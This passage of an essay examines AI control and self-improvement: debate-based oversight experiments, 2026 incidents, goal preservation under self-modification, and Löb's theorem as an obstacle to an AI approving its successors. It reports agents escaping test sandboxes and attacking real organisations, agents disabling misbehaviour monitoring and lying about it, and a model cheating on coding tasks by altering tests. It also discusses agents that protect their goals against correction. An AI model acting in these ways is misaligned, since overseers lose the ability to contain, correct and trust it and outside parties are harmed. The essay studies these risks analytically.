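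*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also tested human judges. Across its experiments, 507 people chose between true and false statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. By design, about half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised individual accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer didn't help. Groups that gave their members' votes different weights reached the highest accuracy, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

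A judge who is right 57.6% of the time has an error rate of 42.4%, just above the 40% at which the accounting AI would do better to ignore its director. The group's error rate of 34.7% is below that limit. These rates come from one deliberately hard set of questions, but even a real improvement may leave an overseer too unreliable to be worth obeying. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that might be chance.

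Debate also relies on the two sides remaining opponents. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. In the model behind *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a judge nearly always accepts an answer that both advisers agree on. This is sensible if the advisers' errors are independent, but two copies of the same AI are likely to make the same mistakes.

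Developers may not be using scalable oversight protocols in production. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading developer doing so. Developers do apply some *AI control* techniques to running agents. These are precautions intended to work even if the AI tries to get round them. But nobody has yet presented a complete argument, backed by evidence, that they would make a powerful and possibly misaligned system safe to deploy.

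### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test that should have kept them isolated, then attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, after exchanging messages that their set-up should have prevented. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Inc. Russia describes their task as almost impossible and reports that OpenAI blamed an unusual combination of test conditions, persistent models and interaction among agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) discusses hard tasks that offered no safe exit and the coverage of the company's safeguards during internal tests.

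Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations. The evaluations dated back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Anthropic then halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September, after another agent got round a restriction on internet access, OpenAI stopped that training run and paused most other work in which its most capable models could use tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests,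 WSJ reports* (2026).

In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). In October it disclosed that agents had disabled an internal system for monitoring misbehaviour (Rao, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, 2026). In one case an agent had switched off automatic alerts, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails, and then lied about it* (2026). Corrigibility includes keeping such safeguards working.

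On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging at least 80 incidents and inadequate safeguards. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer has identified the same problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The same week, OpenAI agreed to give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold some material.

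Developers' own measurements were more reassuring about some dangers. In the system card, or safety report, that it published with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. But that finding concerns what people could do with the model, so it is poor evidence about whether the model stays within its instructions. Mythos 5 was also one of the three models in the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed the following month.

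### From present systems to AGI

The incidents show that an AI can get out of its makers' control without having human-like ambitions or being generally superior to people. The agents did so while apparently trying to better understand how a test was scored. This supports premise 2 for practical control, because the developers were already trying to contain these systems and failed.

They are much weaker evidence that control is impossible. The known causes include faulty test set-ups and external connections that should not have existed. An effective network block would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do, just as the £500 limit works whatever program T does. But developers often want agents that can use the internet, so they can't disconnect all of them.

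The incidents also don't give a failure rate. Eighty failures would be alarming in a thousand runs but might be tolerable in a hundred million if each did little damage. Most of the known cases happened during training or testing, sometimes on tasks that called for hacking, so they don't show how often released products behave the same way. The rise in disclosures since July doesn't show that control is getting worse, because OpenAI has been looking harder and reporting more, which would raise the count even if the failure rate were falling.

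People discovered these incidents and stopped the systems, which is reassuring, but they weren't always quick to discover them. The attack on Hugging Face lasted more than two days. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI established only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. Incidents that nobody noticed are missing from the record. An AGI might be better at avoiding notice, and it would be harder to stop if it had copied itself to computers its makers didn't control.

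Greater capability could also make some failures rarer. An agent that understands its instructions better is less likely to leave its test environment by mistake, and better monitoring models could catch more of those that leave on purpose. Oversight may improve faster than the ability to evade it on some tasks but not on others, as in the games that Engels and colleagues ran.

Control also depends on what people do after a warning. The proposal in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* works only if developers stop building stronger systems once a system has broken out. After July's escape, OpenAI paused, added safeguards and investigated. It restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Then it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, at some commercial cost. If each new model requires a similar decision, practical control depends on every leading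 developer, including those behind their competitors, continuing to make the cautious choice.

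## Would an AGI face its own alignment problem when it improves itself?

Under Premise 3, an AGI is in the same position its makers were in. It is about to create a successor that is more capable than itself and might not share its goals. An older argument suggests that the AGI would at least be careful about this.

### Wanting to keep one's goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that nearly any advanced goal-seeking system will tend to improve itself and protect its goals from change, unless its designers deliberately counteract these tendencies. Both tendencies arise because a change to a system's software affects everything it does afterwards. A chess program that finds a better search method will play better in every future game. But if the change subtly alters the program's goals, it will behave badly from then on by its present standards. In a talk about the paper,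 published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he concluded that such a system would study itself closely before changing anything and would write out its goals explicitly so that later versions could not mistake them.

He allowed a few exceptions. For instance, an AI might deliberately adopt a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating would hurt it too, and let others see the change so that the threat deters them.

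Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, their agent acts on the world and may also change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its utility function (its rule for scoring outcomes). In one of their examples, an agent that plays chess by typing its moves discovers a bug that lets it type a command giving itself a perfect score whatever happens on the board.

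Whether a chess-playing agent types a command that gives it a permanent perfect score depends on how it evaluates the future. A "hedonistic" agent uses whatever utility function it will have at the time, so it types the command and stops caring about chess. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but overlooks that a modified version of itself will act differently. It has no preference between a harmless change and a disastrous one, and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but it doesn't type the command because it foresees that the modified version wouldn't bother to win.

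Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent's later versions go on choosing optimally by its original utility function if:

1. it correctly predicts how each modification will change its behaviour;
2. it judges the results by its present utility function;
3. it starts out choosing optimally;
4. neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on the modifications themselves.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for an agent that changes itself only when it expects a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

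The theorem doesn't stop the agent from hacking the chess program to report false wins. The theorem is also only partly good news for people, because an agent that keeps its goals this well will resist designers who want to correct a mistake in them.

Condition 3 is unrealistic because no real system always chooses optimally. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) relaxed it in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. Their agent may make choices that reduce its total future value by up to ε, measured when it starts. Like Nayebi's corrigible AI, it discounts future rewards by a factor γ per step, so a loss that begins *n* steps after the start counts for only γⁿ of its size. The agent can therefore accept a modification that causes a loss as large as ε/γⁿ, measured at step *n*, up to all the value it could lose.

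Suppose each step is worth at most 1 and γ is 0.9, so that the whole future is worth at most 10. An agent with an ε of 0.01, a thousandth of that total, could be losing about 0.1 of the 10 after 22 steps, 1 after 44 steps and all 10 after 66. The possible loss grows more slowly for a more far-sighted agent. With a γ of 0.999, the same proportional error takes about 6,900 steps to put all the remaining value at risk. Nayebi's theorem about several decisions in a row covers only AIs with a γ below 1/9, for which four steps would be enough.

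An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong goals or beliefs does much better. Self-modification doesn't increase the most it can lose. If γ is 0.9 and its scores are wrong by at most 0.01 a step, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 10, however often it modifies itself. But, as in Nayebi's theorem, the error has to be small in every situation, not just in training.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody corrects the agent. They don't claim that typical agents would deteriorate like this. The agents in both papers can also choose exactly which policy or utility function they will have next, whereas a real AI might have to work out how to produce the successor it wanted.

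### The AI in its makers' position

Salib argues that an AI would find it about as hard to align an improved version of itself as people find it to align AI. Gans had earlier assumed, in an economic model, that an AI couldn't align its successor with its own goals. Salib's examples start with an AI that people trained to make paper clips, and he considers several ways it could build a better AI.

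An AI that makes paperclips could build a separate, stronger AI with a different goal, such as collecting steel for the clips. The steel-collecting AI might then dismantle the first AI's hardware for the metal and resist any attempt to stop it.

It could instead give the successor a copy of its own objective function, the formula that scored its performance in training. If each copy counts only the clips its own system makes, the two systems compete for the same resources, and the successor is stronger. Salib acknowledges that this conflict disappears if both copies count every clip, whichever system makes it.

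The first AI could guarantee that by tying both systems to a single objective function, stored in one place and producing one score. Or it could retrain itself on its existing objective function and become the successor. Salib thinks goal misgeneralisation can still leave the successor misaligned with the first AI's goals, even with the same objective function. Suppose the first AI earned its reward by bending metal into clips. It may have learned to value bending metal for its own sake. A successor trained on the same score might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster, and learn to value casting. The successor would score higher because it makes more clips, but the first AI would consider this a disaster because the metal would go into moulds instead of being bent.

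This is why Salib thinks a readable objective doesn't help. The first AI can read its objective function and paste it into another system, which people can't do with their own values. But the objective function isn't this AI's actual goal. Its actual goal, bending, is spread across billions of numbers in its network. To pass that goal on reliably, it would have to work out how a network encodes its goals, which human researchers haven't managed. He compares this to people and natural selection, which favoured genes that left more descendants. People know this, but few would give up wanting not to starve in return for descendants who were 20% more fertile.

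An AI can avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself, but a goal can refer to whichever system holds it. If the first AI's goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, each copy's goal is to maximise the metal that copy bends, so they are rivals again. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system only for what it does itself. He adds that large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways that don't match their members' goals.

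He considers faster hardware a relatively safe improvement. But a mind running much faster would find the outside world very slow, which might change its priorities. It might also have to build a chip factory, and people could notice that.

Salib's own argument about misgeneralisation gives reason to doubt his claim that the copies would be rivals. "I make clips" and "clips get made" may earn exactly the same reward in training, so a system could learn either goal. The metal-bending AI also doesn't have to train its successor to make paper clips. If it can tell bending from casting, it can watch the successor and reward only bending. The successor might still learn a goal that is only correlated with bending, but that goal could be much closer to what the first AI wants than casting is.

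The comparison with evolution can also support the opposite conclusion. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a forum post replying to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), notes that most people still want children, and many want them to be genetically their own. So people have kept something close to evolution's "objective", even though contraception lets them ignore it. One species is too little evidence to show how far learned goals usually stray.

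Salib also gives more general reasons to expect misgeneralisation. Many different goals would earn reward in training, and concrete goals like bending metal are easier to plan around than abstract ones. Developers also discard systems that openly chase the score. These reasons make it likely that an AI's goals will differ somewhat from its objective function, but they don't settle whether its goals will differ enough from its successor's to matter.

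### Does the AI have an easier task?

People who build an AI have to give it goals, but an AI that improves itself already has goals and only has to preserve them. Critics of Salib's argument think this makes the AI's task much easier.

An AGI that improves itself doesn't have to state its values first, whereas a firm that wants an AI to run its accounts well has to convey somehow what it means by "well". The accounting AI could improve the part of itself that reads invoices and leave alone the part that judges payments. Critics say that finding parts that don't affect an AI's values is easier than finding exactly where those values are. But an AI that doesn't know where its values are can't be sure which parts are safe to change. It could change one part and check whether its decisions changed, but it would learn only about the decisions it checked.

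An AGI could test a change by modifying a copy of itself, keeping the copy isolated and giving both versions the same million problems. Human developers test AI systems too, but they can't compare a system's answers with those of a running copy of themselves. The AGI could also forbid modified copies to copy themselves, and delete each one after its task.

Backups would let an AGI undo a bad change to itself, as long as something still wanted to undo it. Salib argues that a successor with new goals would want to keep them. The original would therefore have to keep control of the off switch, which would put it in the same position as the finance director. The modified copy might behave well only while it was being tested, or it might break out of its enclosure, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

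Simpler goals may also be an advantage. An AI that wants only to make paper clips may find it easier to check a successor's goals than one that cares about the many parts of human welfare. If so, the difficulty of alignment would hold back AIs that care about people while leaving AIs with crude goals free to improve themselves, which would be bad for humanity. But a goal that is simple to describe may not be simple inside a neural network, and Salib doubts that learned goals would be as simple as "bend metal".

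Finally, the AI can choose improvements that don't change its goals. It could add memory, connect a search engine, collect better information or train narrow tools for particular jobs. Good suggested something similar in 1962, when he wrote that a machine should grow larger instead of designing a replacement. Salib accepts that such changes are less risky but expects them to achieve less. He also points out that the risky improvements are equally risky whether people or AIs make them.

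That reply preserves the comparison with human developers, but only for improvements that could change an AI's goals. Safer improvements might make an AI capable enough to escape human control without having to solve an alignment problem of its own. They could also make it better at solving that problem when it later attempted more ambitious improvements.

How much these advantages help depends on how the AI is built. If a program keeps its goal in one file and its planning method in another, it can replace the planner without changing the goal. It can also try to prove that the new planner serves the same goal, although Löb's theorem limits how far it can rely on a successor's proofs. Even if the goal file stays the same, its meaning can change. If the goal is to pay "suppliers", and an improved model of the economy sorts companies into new categories, the program has to decide which of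 the new categories count as suppliers.

A trained network may have no separate place where its goals are stored, and further training can change any part of it. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that today's AIs understand their own networks no better than people understand their own neurons. They expect this to change eventually, perhaps because an AI will design a successor that is easier to understand. But an AI that wanted to move its goals into a clearer design would first have to identify them.

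Copying, testing and faster hardware don't require readable goals, so a neural network would have those advantages too. They make alignment easier for the AI than for its makers, but they don't remove the problem.

### A chain of slightly stronger successors

An AI doesn't have to create a superintelligence in one step. The forum post describes a scenario in which developers build a roughly human-level AI that they can trust, which then builds a slightly more capable AI that *it* can trust, and so on. No system in the chain has to align one vastly more intelligent than itself. The early AIs could also do a great deal of work, since ten thousand AI researchers running at ten times human speed would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year.

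In a second version of the argument, the first AI only has to follow instructions reliably on research projects that would take a human expert 12 months. Developers ask it to build an AI that they can trust with 24-month projects, then ask that AI to build the next. The 12-month AI could check work beyond its own ability by having many copies of itself assess different parts of the work. It could also test its successor on problems to which it knows the answers but its successor doesn't, such as forecasting events that have already happened. In this way, partial alignment with the developers' goals could lead to fuller alignment.

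One objection is that this only divides one large gap into many small ones. The post's answer is that each generation adds to the labor available for overseeing the next, so oversight keeps up with capability. That could happen, but it isn't guaranteed. Engels and colleagues estimated that a chain of overseers would usually fail in three of their four games.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the start of the chain. In a book passage quoted in the post, they argue that a human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem, and that an AI capable of solving it would already be too dangerous to trust. The post's counterargument is that thousands of AIs that can each be trusted with a one-year project might solve it together, without a single genius. A commenter replied that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. Developers can automatically detect some cheating in code,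 for instance by checking whether the AI altered the tests, but they have no comparable check for whether alignment research is sound.

The two sides disagree mainly about premise 2, whether people can build a trustworthy first AI. If the rest of the chain works, it passes on whatever goals the first AI has. If that AI follows human instructions, the chain could produce a superintelligence that also follows them. But an AI that only pretended to follow them could use the same methods to build a superintelligence that pursues the first AI's own goals. A successful chain would therefore be evidence against the second half of the two-part argument and make the first half matter more.

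### When errors add up

If an AGI improves itself repeatedly, a small risk of failure at each step accumulates. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its goals intact, the chance that they survive 100 generations is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Chance that goals survive one step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
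| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Smaller steps are safer individually, but covering the same distance takes more of them. A series of 100 small steps would be safer than a single leap with a 37% chance of success only if each step had less than a 1% chance of failing.

The table assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently. In practice, the same method might work every time or not at all. If there is a 99% chance that a method is sound, and a sound method never fails, the goals have a 99% chance of surviving any number of generations. As with the yearly risk, the total risk could also stay small if the risk per generation fell fast enough, perhaps because later generations got better at alignment. But a method that works on early generations might stop working on much more capable ones.

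Goals can also drift gradually. Suppose each generation adds one unit of drift. If the drift is always in the same direction, it totals 100 units after 100 generations. If the directions are random, they partly cancel out, and the total is typically about 10. If the drift is always in the same direction but each generation first removes a fifth of what it inherited, the total levels off at 5.

But correcting drift requires something to compare the current goals with. Checking each version against the original, rather than against the version before it, would keep small errors from accumulating. An AI could keep its original version running to approve every later change, though that version would eventually have to judge systems far more capable than itself. People could approve the changes instead if the successors remained corrigible, but they would face the same difficulty.

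Without an outside check, each successor will judge itself by its current goals, as condition 2 of the theorem by Everitt and colleagues requires. If those goals have drifted, it will see nothing wrong with them and will protect them from further change. The accounting AI is a partial exception if its real goal is to do whatever the firm wants, because it will then correct a mistaken belief about the firm's wishes. But if it has come to want the quarter to look good, it has no reason to change back.

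Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in reply to the hope that AIs will outgrow their faults. They argue that an AI will fix whatever *it* regards as a flaw, and an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably won't regard its indifference as one. They compare it to a serial killer, who doesn't necessarily become kinder by becoming more intelligent and disciplined.

They also think that self-examination could undo whatever success the developers had. An AI with something like human curiosity might replace that curiosity with a more efficient calculation of what information is worth. This need not contradict Omohundro, who expected AIs to preserve their goals, because the theorem about goal preservation assumes a single utility function. A trained AI may have several conflicting drives that it can't fully satisfy together, so resolving the conflict means favouring some over others.

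Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to resolve such conflicts in ways people wouldn't like, because they expect training to produce strange drives. The forum post is more optimistic. It mentions research in which models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also followed instructions in other languages and in programming. This is some evidence that training can instil a general habit of following instructions, but those models couldn't rewrite themselves.

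An AI with conflicting drives would have to decide which of them to give a successor before it could check whether the successor shared its goals. It would face this problem even if nobody else objected to the outcome.

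## Can an AGI prove that its successor will be trustworthy?

Suppose an AGI has a single clear goal and gives its successor an exact copy of it. This removes the problems of goal misgeneralisation and conflicting drives, but the AGI still has to judge whether the successor will reason well enough to serve the goal. A few mathematicians and computer scientists have studied this idealised case since 2003, mostly for AIs that act only on mathematical proof. Proof is attractive because even a tiny risk in each change can add up over many generations.

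### Judging a successor without predicting it

An AGI would have little reason to build a successor if it could work out every decision the successor would make. It therefore has to judge the successor by how it makes decisions, as Deep Blue's programmers judged the chess computer by how it searched for moves rather than by the moves themselves. LessWrong uses the term *Vingean reflection* for reasoning about a thinking system whose exact outputs the reasoner can't predict, especially a system much like the reasoner.

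The accounting AI can't foresee which payments its successor will make in three years, so its conclusions have to cover every payment the successor might make. For example, it may be able to read the successor's code and establish that the link to the bank opens only after a certain check. Ideally, the AI could approve a slightly better version of itself, which could then approve a slightly better version, and so on. Researchers call this *tiling*, and LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the central question as how the original agent can trust that later ones keep similar goals.

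In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant point out that an AI that builds a successor has all the power in one sense, because it decides exactly what to build, but the successor has all the power in another, because it is so much more intelligent. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both worked, treats reliable reasoning about future versions as one part of keeping an intelligence explosion in line with human interests.

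### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed, on paper, the *Gödel machine*, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. One part of its program works on its task, such as paying invoices. Another part searches for a proof that switching to some new program now gives higher expected utility than continuing to search. It starts from axioms that describe the computer, the program, the surroundings and the utility function. When it finds such a proof, the machine switches. The new program can differ from the old one in any respect, including how it searches for proofs.

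The machine compares each rewrite with further searching, so it doesn't automatically accept the first gain it finds. Suppose one rewrite would gain the accounting AI 5 units of utility but delete its proof searcher, while another hour of searching has a 50% chance of finding a rewrite worth 50. Searching is worth 25 on average, so the machine keeps looking. This is why Schmidhuber could claim that any rewrite the machine makes is the best choice overall, given its axioms, and not just a local gain. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) calls the Gödel machine the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement.

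Like any proof about code, the guarantee depends on its assumptions, here the axioms and the utility function. If the axioms describe the firm's suppliers wrongly, the machine can prove from them that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement. The machine also passes up real improvements when it can't prove their benefit.

Another difficulty arises when the new program will keep rewriting itself based on its own proofs. To count those later rewrites as improvements, the machine has to accept that whatever the new program proves is true. A theorem from 1955 severely limits when it can do so.

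### Löb's theorem

Let F be a formal system that can do basic arithmetic, and write □P for "F can prove P". People who rely on F believe that if F can prove a statement P, then P is true. In symbols, this is □P → P. The logician Martin Löb showed that F itself can prove □P → P only when it can prove P anyway. Demski and Garrabrant write his theorem as

□(□P → P) → □P.

In words, if F proves "if P is provable, then P", it already proves P.

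The proof uses a sentence L that means, in effect, "if F can prove L, then P". Gödel's methods let us write such a sentence in arithmetic. Suppose F proves □P → P.

1. If F can prove L, it can prove what L asserts, which is □L → P.
2. If F can prove L, it can also prove □L, because F can check proofs.
3. So if F can prove L, it can prove P. F can carry out this reasoning too, so it proves □L → □P.
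4. F proves □P → P by assumption, so it proves □L → P.
5. That is exactly what L asserts, so F proves L.
6. F can therefore prove □L, and together with step 4 this gives a proof of P.

For example, let P be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, □P → P means that F never proves 0 = 1, i.e. that F is consistent. By Löb's theorem, F can prove this only if it can also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent F can't prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which posed a problem for Lucas and Penrose.

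The theorem can also mislead an AI that reasons about its own choices. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a program that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this brings more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If the program finds a proof of P, it takes the $5. P is then true, because the program doesn't take the $10 and logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true. The program can prove all of this, so it can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem it can then prove P, so it takes the $5 if it searches for long enough.

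### Why an AI can't approve its equal

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to successors. Their AI, Version 1, takes an action only after proving in F that the action is safe, meaning that it either achieves the AI's goal or changes nothing important. Building a successor, Version 2, is also an action, and Version 2 will follow the same rule.

1. Version 1 may build Version 2 only if it can prove in F that everything Version 2 does will be safe.
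2. Version 1 can't list those actions in advance. By reading the code, however, it can prove that Version 2 takes an action only after proving in F that the action is safe.
3. To get from "Version 2 has proved that this action is safe" to "this action is safe", Version 1 has to prove □P → P, where P is "this action is safe", and it has to do so for every possible action.
4. By Löb's theorem, F would then prove that every possible action is safe, including emptying the firm's bank account.
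5. So unless F proves falsehoods, Version 1 can't complete the proof, and it doesn't build Version 2.

The argument applies even if Version 2 is no more intelligent than Version 1. Version 1 has the same difficulty with an exact copy of itself, or with the program it will be tomorrow. A successor that uses a stronger proof system is no easier to approve, because the stronger system proves everything F proves, so Version 1 would have to trust F in order to trust it.

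*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a similar problem between an AI and an assistant it builds. The assistant reasons in the same system as the AI and reports when it has proved that an action is allowed. The AI can't act on the report until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, even though it can already establish how the check will turn out. Nor can it act on a short proof that a longer proof exists, so if the longer proof would take a billion years to write out, the AI can't act.

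Löb's theorem rules out one kind of guarantee, a proof in the AI's own system. It has no bearing on how likely a successor is to misbehave. Version 2 may be perfectly safe, and a person who believes that F is sound can conclude that it is.

The obstacle also arises only when safety depends on the successor's conclusions being true. Suppose Version 2 can reach the bank only through the payment program with the £500 limit. Version 1 can then prove that no single payment will exceed £500, because the limit holds whatever Version 2 believes. Amin proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that self-modifying systems should attach a proof to each change, so that people can prove facts about the whole system even as it changes. That works as long as the proof checker stays the same. An AGI that wanted to replace the checker, or adopt a better proof system than F, would run into Löb's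 theorem again.

### Successors with weaker proof systems

The simplest way out is to give the successor a weaker proof system than its maker's. Call ordinary arithmetic level 0. Level 1 adds the assumption that everything level 0 proves is true, and level 2 adds the same assumption about level 1. Three generations might then look like this:

| Generation | Proof system | Strongest successor it can approve |
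|---|---|---|
| First | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| Second | Level 1 | Level 0 |
| Third | Level 0 | Something weaker than ordinary arithmetic |

Starting at a higher level only delays reaching level 0. An AI that began at level 1,000 and changed itself once a day would get there in less than three years. An AI could even start with the assumptions of every numbered level at once, but its first successor would have to use one particular level, such as level 1,000,000, and each later successor would have to use a lower one.

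Each generation can also prove less mathematics than the one before, which is the opposite of self-improvement. In a puzzle called the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new branches after each cut, more each time. The player always wins eventually, whatever moves she makes. Level 0 can prove this for hydras of any given height, but not for all heights at once. Level 1 can prove it for all heights because it includes the assumption that level 0's proofs are right. So the second generation in the table can prove something that the third can't.

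### Putting it off for ever

If each version assumed that the next version's proofs were right, no version would have to be weaker than the last. But Yudkowsky showed with his *procrastination paradox* that an AI that trusts its future self this freely may never get anything done.

Suppose the accounting AI has to pay a supplier at some point. There is no deadline and no penalty for waiting, and paying takes a little effort. The AI may leave the job until tomorrow only if it can prove that the supplier will eventually get the money. It reasons as follows:

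1. Tomorrow's version will follow the same rule, so it will either pay or prove that the supplier will get the money later.
2. If it pays, the supplier gets the money.
3. If it proves that the supplier will get the money later, that is true, because tomorrow's proofs are right.
4. In both cases the supplier gets the money, so there is no need to pay today.

Tomorrow's version and every later version reason the same way, so each one "proves" that the supplier will get the money, but none of them pays.

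A deadline would prevent this. If the payment is due on the 30th, the version running that day can't leave it to a later one, so it pays. The version running on the 29th then has a good reason to rely on it. Without a deadline, each version relies on the next, which relies on the one after that, and no version ever has to pay. A good repair therefore has to let an AI approve a successor equal to itself without also letting it approve an endless series of versions that each leave the task to the next.

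### Repairs, and what each gives up

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two partial repairs themselves. The first is an infinite series of proof systems, each of which assumes that the next one's proofs are right. This alone leads to a contradiction, because the first system can renumber its own proofs into proofs in the second, and so ends up assuming that its own proofs are right. To avoid this, they had system number *n* make the assumption only if *n* does not encode a proof that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, contradicts itself. If set theory is consistent, every number meets this condition. The systems can check any particular number but can't prove that all numbers meet the condition, and this gap blocks the renumbering. But the first system can prove that some number fails, so an AI using it would conclude that set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician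 believes.

Their second repair gives the AI a counter, *k*, whose size it can't determine. As long as *k* is above zero, the AI may trust a successor whose counter is one lower. People outside the system can suppose that *k* is as large as they like, so the trust can last for any number of generations. But the AI has to attach "if *k* is large enough" to its conclusions, and it isn't clear what *k* would mean to a working AI.

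Weaver changes what the AI must establish before it acts. He adds to arithmetic the notion that a sentence is *assertible*, meaning roughly that a perfect justification for it exists. His system can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. An AI allowed to make a payment once it establishes that the payment is assertibly safe could therefore use its assistant's report without checking the proof.

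Weaver's system could also handle a case that a more obvious fix can't. That fix lets the AI act whenever it proves that a proof of safety exists. Suppose the AI has proved only that *either* the payment is safe *or* a proof of its safety exists. The obvious fix doesn't let it pay, because it hasn't proved either half. In Weaver's system, both halves imply that the payment is assertibly safe, so the AI can pay.

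The AI can't infer "true" from "assertible", because Löb's theorem would then apply again. It also can't assume that every sentence is either assertible or not, because that causes problems for a sentence that denies its own assertibility. Weaver proves that if the arithmetic he starts from is sound, his system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. This should reassure people who already trust the arithmetic, but the AI can't prove it for itself.

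Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, considers knowledge and belief instead of proof. He identifies four conditions that together produce Löb's theorem:

- The agent can think about sentences that refer to themselves, like L.
- It believes whatever follows from its beliefs by a simple logical step.
- It believes every theorem of its logic.
- If it believes something, it also believes that it believes it.

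The most popular logics of knowledge and belief meet the last three conditions, and Ahrenbach argues that any agent that reasons like a human meets the first. Logics of knowledge also include the rule that whatever an agent knows is true. Combined with Löb's theorem, that rule implies that the agent knows every statement, true or false. Ahrenbach offers two logics that avoid this result. He treats the first three conditions as fixed, so the natural one to give up is the fourth. An agent that doesn't meet the fourth condition can have beliefs that it doesn't realise it has, as people often do. But an AI that works by formal proof can't give up the corresponding condition, because a program that can check proofs can also prove that it has found one.

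Other repairs use probabilities. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz showed that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, as long as it is never certain of their exact values. If it gives a statement a probability of 70%, it can be certain that the figure is between 69.99% and 70.01%, but not that the figure is exactly 70%.

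This small uncertainty prevents contradictions from sentences like "the system gives this sentence a probability below 50%". If the system gave it less than 50%, it would be certain that it had done so, and so certain that the sentence was true. If it gave the sentence more than 50%, it would be certain that the sentence was false. The only consistent probability is exactly 50%, with the system unsure whether its own probability is below 50%. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist, but gives no way to compute them. Benja Fallenstein later found that the procrastination paradox can return in this setting.

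*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, gives a method that a computer can follow. It treats the probabilities of mathematical statements as prices in a betting market, where a ticket pays £1 if its statement is true. The prices change each day so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant's team proved that such a market eventually learns to trust its own later prices. Roughly, on the assumption that a ticket will cost 90p next year, its price today is about 90p. The market also gives a higher and higher probability to F producing no contradiction within, say, the next billion steps of proof. This doesn't prove that F is consistent, but it may be enough to act on.

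These guarantees hold only in the long run. Nobody can tell in general how many days the market needs before its trust in itself is reliable, and the known method is far too slow for practical use. The guarantees also cover only the market's trust in its own later beliefs, not trust in the actions of a different, more intelligent system. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a project on when one logical inductor should trust another. In Demski's model, one inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress by AI, so an answer would also bear on people's trust in AI.

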